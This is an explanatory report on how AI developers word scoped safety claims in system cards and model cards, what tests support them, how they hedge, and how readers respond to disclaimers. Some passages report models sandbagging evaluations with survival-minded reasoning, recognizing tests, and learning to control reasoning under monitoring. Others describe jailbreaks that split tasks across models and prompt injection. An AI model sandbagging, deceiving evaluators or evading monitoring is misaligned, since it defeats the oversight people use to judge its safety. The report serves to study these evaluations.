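# What narrowly scoped safety claims in AI documentation commit developers to

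## What is a narrowly scoped safety claim?

A narrowly scoped safety claim, or scoped claim for short, is a statement by an AI developer that a model behaved safely, or poses little risk, within stated limits, such as particular tests, conditions, versions or dates. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish many such statements with each major model. Customers read them when choosing a product. Regulators, investors and the lawyers of injured people may read them later, often after something has gone wrong. Whether the developer can be held to a claim depends on which body of law applies: warranty, product liability, consumer deception, the new statutes on frontier AI (the most capable models) or securities disclosure. Analysis under any of these starts with the claim's wording, which is unusual in AI safety documents.

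### The documents

Safety statements appear in five main kinds of document. A model card is a short document on one model's intended uses, test results and limits. Google publishes them for dozens of its models, and Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, calls them "simple, structured overviews". A system card is a developer's report, published with a model or product, on its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. A safety framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's main one is the Responsible Scaling Policy. A trust center is a company web page that tells customers about its security, privacy and safety practices and certifications.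 Terms of service are the contract a customer accepts to use the product.

These kinds of documents overlap. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's frontier AI statute and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but hosts it on its trust center, where business customers check security practices. Its developer site lists commercial terms, consumer terms, the usage policy and system cards in the same menu. In the model card for a robotics model, Google DeepMind (2026) told companies building on the model that their access is "subject to relevant terms of use" and linked to the contracts. One launch can also produce several documents. For Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026, Google published a post by two of its staff, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), along with an updated model card and a long technical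 report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026). The report has separate headings for the scope and the key assumptions of its loss-of-control assessment.

The developer writes all of these and mostly reports its own tests. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house and brought in outside testers for some of the rest. The readers are more varied. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, describes model cards as suited to machine learning and data science specialists, and system cards as a help to organizations deciding whether to buy and install an AI system. Independent reviewers read them too. The Norwegian research center Simula compared one Anthropic card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*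 says it assesses the transparency and verifiability of the documentation, not the models themselves.

Model cards date from a 2018 proposal, according to Sidhpurwala and colleagues. Meta later formalized the system card, arguing that risk arises in the whole system (data, model and product together), so documenting only the model misses much of it. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted the name, Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve the same purpose, and Google has stayed with model cards. The companies share no standard format. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate and inappropriate uses. Fortune (2025) recalled this promise when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

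### The parts of a scoped claim

A complete scoped claim has six parts: what the developer tested, under which conditions, by which measure, against which threshold, on which date, and with what certainty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on February 5, 2026, for a model that writes software, has examples of all six.

Developers often test something slightly different from what they sell. OpenAI paid for or organized 3,526 hours of red teaming, in which people tried to defeat the Safety Reasoner, a monitoring model that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests and answers. But the Safety Reasoner was attached to earlier models at the time, from GPT-5.2-thinking in December 2025 to GPT-5.2-Codex in January 2026. OpenAI disclosed this and added that newer versions could change some results, "but likely not significantly". The outside evaluators Irregular and Apollo Research tested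 a "near-final, representative version". Tests can also be incomplete. Because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a public benchmark on breaking into web applications.

The test conditions determine how far a result applies to ordinary use. OpenAI reported how often GPT-5.3-Codex produced forbidden content in conversation, but it does not intend the model for conversation, and it wrote in the same paragraph that it did not believe these tests were "reflective of real-world risk" for a coding model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card shows how much results can differ when only one condition changes. Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests in seven languages. The model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time through the programming interface with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places before a conversation), and 99.53%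 of the time on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, with a near-final version of that site's system prompt. The failure rate was therefore about eleven times as high through the programming interface (5.33% versus 0.47%). Neither figure includes the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, and Anthropic graded strictly, so some of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail.

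A reported number makes little sense without the measure behind it. For forbidden content, OpenAI used a metric called "not_unsafe", which records whether the output broke OpenAI's own policy. A response that the policy allows counts as a success, even if others would object to it. For its cybersecurity monitor, OpenAI listed "system reliability" above 99.9%. In the same table, it listed recall, the share of harmful or high-risk prompts that the monitor caught, at 77.8% on a deliberately difficult set of user prompts. A reader could easily mistake the 99.9% for the share of attackers caught.

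A threshold defines what result would have counted as a problem. OpenAI describes its thresholds in words: a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and in AI self-improvement if it is equivalent to a "performant mid-career research engineer". OpenAI also sets numerical marks on particular tests, but it called strong results on all three of its cybersecurity tests "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level, so someone still has to decide whether a model has reached it. Anthropic's thresholds work in a similar way. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which reviews the card for Anthropic's newest model, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model fell short of the company's second biological-weapons threshold but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher score would have crossed it. I think that complaint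 is fair for any claim of the form "below our threshold".

The date matters because models, safeguards and policies keep changing. OpenAI noted that its red-teaming results were based "on an earlier version of the policy" that defines dangerous content, so the numbers were already slightly out of date when published. Anthropic handles this problem by publishing a system card with each model and, on a separate schedule, a risk report on all of its models. The August 2026 risk report describes the company's models and actions as of July 15.

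A claim's stated certainty needs the most careful reading. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, though the company wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model belonged there. OpenAI had excluded earlier models from the High level because they failed at least one of its three cybersecurity tests, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. Passing does not prove High capability, because the tests leave out things that real attackers face, such as defenders who respond. But OpenAI no longer had its earlier reason for exclusion, so it said it "cannot rule out" the High level and applied the matching safeguards. The evidence was mixed. The model completed 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's emulated networks but none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks that Irregular ran.

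Doubt made OpenAI more cautious here, but it can also have the opposite effect. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets. Both companies were open about a weak test, but a reader who sees only that both "expressed uncertainty" will miss that OpenAI assumed the worse answer while Anthropic left the question open.

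### Four kinds of hedge

A hedge is wording that lowers the certainty or reach of a statement. These documents use four kinds of hedges, which matter in different ways once somebody relies on the text.

Limits on test conditions define the circumstances a result covers. The phrase "in a conversational setting" is one such limit, and so is OpenAI's caution that Apollo's sabotage tests used short tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Google sometimes sets these limits by cross-reference. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* refers readers to the card for an older model, Gemini 3 Flash, for known limitations, evaluation approach and safety policies. The company's index dates the older card to December 2025 and the newer one to May 2026. Readers have to work out which of the older model's limits still apply to the newer model.

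A developer can limit a safety claim by stating how sure it is. Anthropic wrote that it had not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a technique for getting around safeguards, and Anthropic's example of a critical one is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, and effective across many tasks on a model that adds a lot to an attacker's abilities. The statement doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on the model and found no universal jailbreak. But in four sessions, its testers produced a working exploit by splitting the job into innocent-looking requests and having a second, weaker model do the critical steps. Anthropic disclosed these results two pages after its original statement, which remains accurate.

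Statements of purpose describe what a developer intends a safeguard to do. OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards are "designed to impede and disrupt threat actors". That sentence stays true even if the safeguards fail, as long as OpenAI did design them for that purpose. They did sometimes fail in testing. Red teamers submitted 21 attempts at a universal jailbreak against the Safety Reasoner, of which six worked completely and 14 partly, and the UK AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak of its own in about ten hours. Some statements of purpose also include a claim that can be checked. OpenAI wrote that the sandbox around its coding agent is designed to disable network access by default, and anybody with the software can check whether it does.

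A safety claim may hold only for a limited time if the developer reserves the right to change the document or the practice it describes. Google DeepMind writes in its *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card (2026) that model cards "may be updated from time to time". OpenAI wrote that its definitions of dangerous cybersecurity content "may continue to change in the future". In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, it also said that its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous about safeguards for models used inside the company, and that a later version would make the intended meaning explicit. Critics later disputed this reading of the framework. Developers differ in how visible they make their changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 opens with a dated changelog, whose entries for June 11, two days after release, include corrected model names on several figures. Google's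 index gives only one date for each card, so readers can see that a card may have changed but not what changed.

Developers have a good reason to hedge, because an unqualified claim would be false. No company can honestly write that its model never produces dangerous instructions, because its own tests show that the model sometimes does. OpenAI wrote that defenses are "never 100% robust to adversarial attacks", and Anthropic does not expect its classifiers, the automated filters around the model, to be "perfectly robust". Some limits also protect the public. OpenAI's card summarizes a longer internal report on safeguards, and the company held back details that might help attackers. But an accurate hedge can also be useful in court, so readers cannot tell from "we have not found evidence" alone whether a developer chose the phrase for scientific or legal reasons.

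Developers also tend to hedge less in text written for customers. Anthropic writes on its launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards". The sentence includes no test, measure or date.

### Two invented claims and four legal terms

Real cards are long and change often, which makes it hard to compare how different laws treat them. Two sentences invented for this report make the comparison easier.

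The example claim is scoped, like those found in system cards: "In 1,000 single-message tests before release, the model gave no self-harm instructions. Longer conversations were not tested." The broad claim is one that might appear on a trust center: "Our models are rigorously tested for safety."

| Part | Example claim | Broad claim |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer tested | One model, version unnamed | "Our models", apparently all of them |
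| Conditions | Single messages only | None given |
| Measure | Whether the model gave self-harm instructions, judge unnamed | "Safety", undefined |
| Threshold | None given, only a count of zero | None given |
| Date | Before release | None given |
| Certainty | Flat statement of a result, with an admitted gap | Flat statement |

The example claim is narrower than the broad one but still incomplete. A parent or a school would want to know who wrote the 1,000 messages and who decided what counted as an instruction. The gap it admits is realistic. Anthropic tests single messages and longer conversations separately, and its reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the same conversation.

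Four legal terms come up in nearly every dispute over sentences like these, though their details vary between laws. One is "representation", a statement of fact that the law may let others rely on. The example claim contains at least two representations. The first is that the tests produced no self-harm instructions, which someone could check against the developer's records. The second, "Longer conversations were not tested", is easier to overlook because it looks like a disclaimer. It would be false if the developer had tested longer conversations and left out the results because it disliked them.

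A representation is material if it is important enough to affect a reasonable person's decision. The self-harm result would probably be material to a school choosing a homework assistant for teenagers, and much less so to a warehouse that uses the same model to sort invoices. Reliance means acting, or not acting, because of a representation. The school relies on the example claim if it reads the sentence and buys the product partly for that reason, but not if nobody there opened the system card, which is probably common with 200-page documents. Only some laws require an injured person to prove reliance.

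Puffery is praise too vague for a court to treat as a statement of fact, such as a café's boast of the best coffee in town. The broad claim is borderline. "Rigorously" sounds like praise, and "safety" could mean almost anything, but "tested" is harder to dismiss as puffery because a company either ran tests on its models or did not. When Fortune asked about the missing Gemini 2.5 Pro card, a Google DeepMind spokesperson gave a similarly broad answer, saying that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including "assurance evaluations". The spokesperson claimed that tests took place before release but gave no result that anyone could later show to be wrong.

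## How much does a scoped test result show about a model in use?

Suppose the example claim is true, and a developer sent its model 1,000 single messages before release without getting any self-harm instructions. A school that is about to offer the model to its pupils wants to know how often it will give them such instructions. The school can rely on the test result only as far as the pupils' use resembles the test. Pupils have long conversations, and they may get a later version of the model with different safeguards around it. Some will push harder than the testers did, and the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Even without these differences, 1,000 tests are weaker evidence than most readers would expect.

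### What 1,000 clean tests prove

A model that gives self-harm instructions in 0.1% of messages would pass 1,000 independent tests in a row about 37% of the time (0.999^1000). At a failure rate of 0.3%, it would do so about 5% of the time. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%, the value of p that solves (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05. The "rule of three", a common shortcut, approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of tests when none have failed.

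A million similar one-message conversations could therefore contain up to about 3,000 failures. This is an upper limit, and the real number could be zero. But the developer would need about three million failure-free tests to lower the limit to one failure per million conversations.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real messages, and that the grader catches every bad answer. If the developer wrote 50 requests and reworded each one 20 times, the 1,000 tests may carry little more information than 50 would, and the upper bound for 50 clean tests is about 6%. If the grader, often another AI model, misses half of the bad answers, the upper bound for 1,000 clean tests doubles to 0.6%.

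Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI builds its main content tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes an attempt to get closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took recent conversations with an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, without users' identifying details. It had the new model rewrite the last answer in each and labeled the results automatically. From these, it estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy.

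That leaves about 466 violations per million outputs. OpenAI expects the real rate to be lower, because the estimate does not account for the other safeguards around the model. I would trust this kind of figure more than a count of zero on invented prompts. However, the older model wrote all the earlier answers in each conversation, so the method cannot detect a new model that goes wrong gradually over many turns of its own.

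### Long conversations

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of turns, where a turn is one message and its answer. If the turns are independent, the chance of no failures in 100 turns is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so about 9.5% of 100-turn conversations would contain at least one failure. For 300-turn conversations, the share is 26%.

Turns in a real conversation depend on each other, because the model reads the earlier conversation before each answer. One bad answer can make another more likely, so failures may be concentrated in a few conversations while most users never see one. The failure rate can also rise as a conversation gets longer. A model that fails on 0.1% of opening turns could therefore produce very different total numbers of failures, depending on which of these effects occur.

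| How failures occur over 100 turns | Conversations with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of turns fail, all in the same few conversations | 0.1% |
| 0.1% of turns fail, independently | 9.5% |
| 0.1% of turns fail, never two in one conversation | 10% |
| 0.1% for 50 turns, then 1% for 50 turns, independently | 42% |

A single-message test measures only the opening turn, so it cannot tell the school which row applies.

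The gap between scoped test results and a model's behavior in use is now part of a lawsuit against OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which was then running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, cite the system card that OpenAI published that August for a later model, GPT-5. They say it shows that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in tests with single prompts, but 73.5% in conversations with several rounds. They infer that OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with isolated prompts, although it had designed the model for long conversations. According to the complaint, Adam sent more than 300 messages in a single day in his final weeks.

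If those figures are right, the first sentence of the example claim would have been roughly true of GPT-4o, even though it failed about a quarter of the longer tests. But the drop of 26.5 percentage points does not measure the effect of length alone. OpenAI describes the conversation benchmarks in its later cards as deliberately difficult. If the GPT-4o score came from a similar set, harder prompts probably explain part of the drop.

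OpenAI itself has provided better evidence that conversation length matters. On the day the Raines first sued, it published a post saying that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. In long ones, according to the post, which the complaint quotes, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI gave the example of a model that correctly points to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, offers an answer that goes against its safeguards.

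The Raines do not think conversation length is the main problem. They call OpenAI's explanation a distraction from its decision to drop an earlier rule that ChatGPT must refuse to discuss self-harm, and say ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. If they are right, longer tests alone would not have been enough, because a test of whether a model follows the developer's policy can't show that the policy itself is dangerous.

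OpenAI has since improved its tests. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, it introduced simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which an adversarial simulated user reacts to the model's answers. The new tests check every answer, while the standard ones grade only the last answer in a conversation. However, OpenAI reports the share of individual messages that comply with its policy, not the share of conversations that stay safe throughout, so a score of 99.9% per message would fit any of the first three rows of the table.

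### Versions and safeguards

A test result applies to one version of a model, and versions with the same name can differ a lot. In an addendum on sensitive conversations, OpenAI compared the GPT-5 of August 15, 2025 with the GPT-5 of October 3. On difficult mental health prompts, the August version scored 27.3% and the October version 92.6%. On emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, the scores were 50.7% and 97.6%. OpenAI described both evaluations as new, so a customer who had read only the launch results would not have known how badly the August version did on them.

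Newer versions are not always safer. In OpenAI's card for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on mental health, compared with 94.4% for the October version of GPT-5 Instant. The tests also seem to have changed. What appears to be the August version of GPT-5 scored 68.8% on emotional reliance in the same card, compared with 50.7% in the addendum. A customer comparing scores across documents could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

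Safeguards are a separate problem, because a developer can test a model with them and then run it without them. Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons. It disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that these classifiers had not run on its contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the report. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. Results from tests with the classifiers on could have been accurate throughout that period without applying to those chats.

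Tests that leave out safeguards usually overstate how much harmful content reaches users. OpenAI's harassment estimate for GPT-5.4 Thinking covers only the model, without its safeguards, so it probably overstates how often users receive harassing content. Readers need to know which setup the developer tested before they can guess whether a figure is too high or too low.

### Hidden abilities and recognized tests

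For dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to get a high one, a process researchers call elicitation. OpenAI calls its capability results for GPT-5.4 Thinking a lower bound, because better prompting, further training, longer runs or different software around the model could reveal greater capability.

A test can understate a model's ability when the model refuses to answer. On a biology test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave deliberately limited answers 30% of the time, while GPT-5.2-Codex did so 0.1% of the time. GPT-5.2 Thinking therefore scored lower partly because it withheld answers. OpenAI cautiously counts such refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Irregular had a similar problem with GPT-5.3-Codex, which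 sometimes gave up or asked for hints against instructions, so Irregular restarted it and made it continue.

The number of attempts matters as well. In OpenAI's emulated networks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. This rule makes sense for a dangerous ability because an attacker can keep trying. A determined teenager can also ask the same question again, but nothing in the example claim indicates that the testers sent any message more than once.

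A test can also be too similar to the data a model was trained on. OpenAI tests its models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI drew both of its tests from the same data it had used in training, and said the results do not represent how well the model handles new attacks. A customer who missed that caveat could easily take the scores as evidence that the model is protected against such attacks.

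Test recognition is harder to correct for. The bound of 0.3% applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. A model that recognizes a test might follow rules that it breaks elsewhere, or hide an ability by answering badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it does either, repeating the test does not help, because every result has the same bias.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex and reported, in OpenAI's card, that the model sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a goal that would reward this. In some cases, the model's written reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo found that covert deceptive behavior was rare overall. These results show that a model can treat a question as a test with consequences and change its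 answer. They don't show how often the model recognizes tests, or that a model would hide a tendency to give self-harm instructions.

Evaluators partly rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch this. *Progress Report* (2025), a summary of summer 2025 by the nonprofit evaluator METR, says that METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning before release. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating.

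This check works only while the reasoning is honest and readable. OpenAI warned that tests could overestimate how well-behaved a model is if it learns to change its reasoning in response to monitoring. To measure this ability, the company gave models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions to control their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 0.3% of cases where its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These low rates were reassuring in March 2026, but later models may be better at controlling their reasoning. The tasks also measure only whether a model can follow such instructions, not whether it would hide something unprompted.

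Testing on real conversations may help more, since they should be harder for a model to tell apart from ordinary use. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking this way for several kinds of deception, using the same resampled traffic as for harassment.

### What outside evaluators can add

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what an outsider with good access can find. The disputed part concerned automated R&D, in which AI systems do AI research themselves. Anthropic rated the risk as low, but the security blogger's commentary pointed out that its best task-based tests had saturated. Models scored too well for the tests to tell stronger ones apart. Anthropic also had to judge how much AI was speeding up its own research.

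Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of its report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

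Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", and I agree. The public statement may have matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was.

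In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with the overall conclusion that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic had just written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

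On the same day, METR published its own estimate of the speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside the company for eleven weeks, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR was not paid for the work. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Even with this much access, METR could not be certain whether the true figure was above or below two.

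Outside readers can check even less. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate concern, and METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But the public has to trust METR's judgment on the rest.

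Other reviews give outsiders less to work with. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their assessment for METR solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review, but they called their work "relatively lightweight" and expected different terms in future. Reviewers working this way can find a weak argument, but they are much less likely to discover a test that the developer ran and left out.

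Outside reviews can also go out of date. METR's November review covered the models as they stood in July, and Anthropic may have changed them since. Testing is also getting harder for everyone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming more difficult to measure.

For the example claim, an evaluator with full access to the developer's records could confirm the count of zero, check the grading and find out whether the developer had tested any longer conversations. This would make the claim more trustworthy, but the upper bound would still be 0.3% for single messages. Somebody would have to test long conversations to learn how the model behaves in them with pupils.

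## How do users and business customers read hedged statements?

A school that reads the whole example claim learns that the developer did not test longer conversations. But the people choosing the product may stop at the first sentence, or remember only that the model gave no self-harm instructions. Researchers have examined how people read qualified claims, first in studies of advertisements and more recently of chatbots. In most of their experiments, a qualifier or general warning changed readers' beliefs less than its wording would suggest.

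### Advertisements

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, paid for an unusually direct test of how consumers read "up to" claims. Hastak and Murphy (2012), in *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim*, studied a print advertisement with the slogan "PROVEN TO SAVE UP TO 47% ON YOUR HEATING AND COOLING BILLS!" Interviewers at malls in five US markets showed each of 360 homeowners one of three versions: the original, one without "up to", and one that kept "up to" but added a box stating that the average owner saves about 25%. The interviewers took the advertisement away before asking questions.

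| Result | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%", with the 25% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the ad implied that at least half of users save about 47% | 48.2% | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| Personally believed that at least half do | 43.0% | 45.2% | 42.6% |
| Personally believed that all or almost all do | 26.3% | 23.5% | 13.0% |
| Mean savings that people expected | 37.1% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

The words "up to" made no significant difference to any of these answers. The box halved the share of people with the most extreme belief but hardly changed the average savings people expected. Only 26.1% of those who saw the version with the box remembered both the box and its figure, and 43% of this group still thought the ad implied that at least half of users save about 47%. Each version had only about 115 readers, so a difference between percentages near 50% had to be about 13 points to be statistically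 significant, and the study may have missed smaller effects. Hastak later told Today that people "process the ad as a whole" and don't necessarily read everything in detail.

About 61% of respondents believed that the window company had done tests to support its savings claim. Some people agree with almost any statement, so Hastak and Murphy subtracted the average share who agreed with two control statements, such as that the windows were burglar proof, which left 46%. AI developers do test their models, so the same belief about them would usually be correct. But people who read the broad claim "Our models are rigorously tested for safety" may also assume that the tests covered their own use.

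Disclaimers also did poorly in earlier FTC-funded research on testimonials. In *The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication*, Hastak and Mazis (2003) used a dietary supplement booklet made up entirely of praise from customers, most of them older people. *Disclosure Statements In Testimonial Ads Largely Ineffective*, a summary of two such studies in the trade newsletter The Tan Sheet, reported that the disclaimers did little to help people understand how well the products worked. Taha and Petrocelli explain in *Advertising Opinions* that people often assume unusually good results are typical, so the FTC requires advertisers who feature such results to disclose the typical ones as well.

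Another FTC study found that "strong" disclaimers on health claims can significantly change how much scientific proof people think there is for a claim, according to The Tan Sheet's *Health Claims Conveying Limits To Scientific Support Evaluated In FTC Study*.

These experiments measure what people believe, not whether the law treats those beliefs as reasonable. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2012), the FTC can treat an interpretation as reasonable even if only a significant minority of consumers hold it. The firm said this covered the 25% to 30% of people who took "up to 47%" to mean that all or almost all users would save that much, and the 13% to 22% who did so in the version with the box. The FTC said that advertisers who use "up to" should be able to show that consumers are likely to get the maximum result under normal circumstances. The "reasonable consumer" of advertising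 law can therefore be someone who skips the qualifier, even if most readers do not. The FTC also judges the net impression of the whole advertisement, while contract law often holds customers to terms they never read.

### Warnings on chatbots

OpenAI's best-known hedge is the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students. In each of three deliberately ambiguous cases, students chose between two diagnoses and then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing for the other one. They switched 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

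The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. Students rarely followed the advice even without a warning, so the notice could not have reduced their reliance much. The confidence interval is also wide enough to include both a halving and a doubling of the odds of switching. Because the cases were ambiguous, switching was not necessarily a mistake. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how a warning would affect a teenager who trusts a chatbot completely.

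*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports an experiment with 400 people in which a similar notice helped with one of two tasks. Participants answered two difficult questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it deliberately wrong, and could change their answers. For about a quarter of them, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. This group was better than the control group at following good advice and rejecting bad advice on the law school questions, but not on the jars. Bo and colleagues also cautioned that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

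The largest of these experiments is closest to the conversations at issue in the Raine lawsuit, though its subject was much milder. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real conflict from their lives. They instructed the chatbot to treat each participant's behavior as justified. Some participants saw no banner, and some saw only a notice that the chatbot was AI, which had no detectable effect. Others saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and one version added a line about harm to relationships and well-being. Both warnings reduced trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the measure. Neither significantly changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

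Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such labels may give a false sense of protection. I think their evidence is good but not conclusive. They had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter, but their confidence intervals for how right people felt include a benefit of up to 0.20.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on whether people notice AI errors, including the trial with medical students and the experiment with jars. They found that general warnings had the "weakest and most mixed effects" of the measures studied. They also argue that a company's marketing can cancel its own disclaimer, because people who hear that a tool is reliable or already vetted may see no need to check it. If so, a school that first sees the broad claim on a trust center may read the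 example claim less carefully. No experiment in their review tested the two kinds of claim together.

A disclaimer might even increase trust by making its author look honest. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a high school student's survey of 52 people, describes a respondent who had more confidence in the information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Readers of a candid system card could react the same way, but the survey cannot show how common this reaction is. Its main measure also looks unreliable, because people who saw no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as people who saw one (3.23 to 3.40).

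### Specific warnings

Hedges seem to help more when they point to the particular answers that are likely to be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI system which piece to place. When participants saw only the AI's ordinary messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong moves. When each message also described the chosen piece precisely, and expressed doubt if the move was wrong, they accepted only 36% of the wrong moves but still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

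This worked because the researchers already knew which moves were wrong. When they used the model's own uncertainty to decide where to add doubts, they often questioned moves that didn't warrant it. People deferred to these doubts without making better decisions. A developer deciding what to hedge in a system card has a similar problem, since it can warn precisely only about failures it has found.

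Blanchard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about warnings written in advance, citing an experiment in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. By this standard, "Longer conversations were not tested" is probably more useful to a school than "can make mistakes", because the school can see where to be careful. But the descriptions in the experiment covered known weaknesses, and this statement only reports a gap in testing. OpenAI's August 2025 statement that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations is closer to those descriptions.

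### Who reads a system card?

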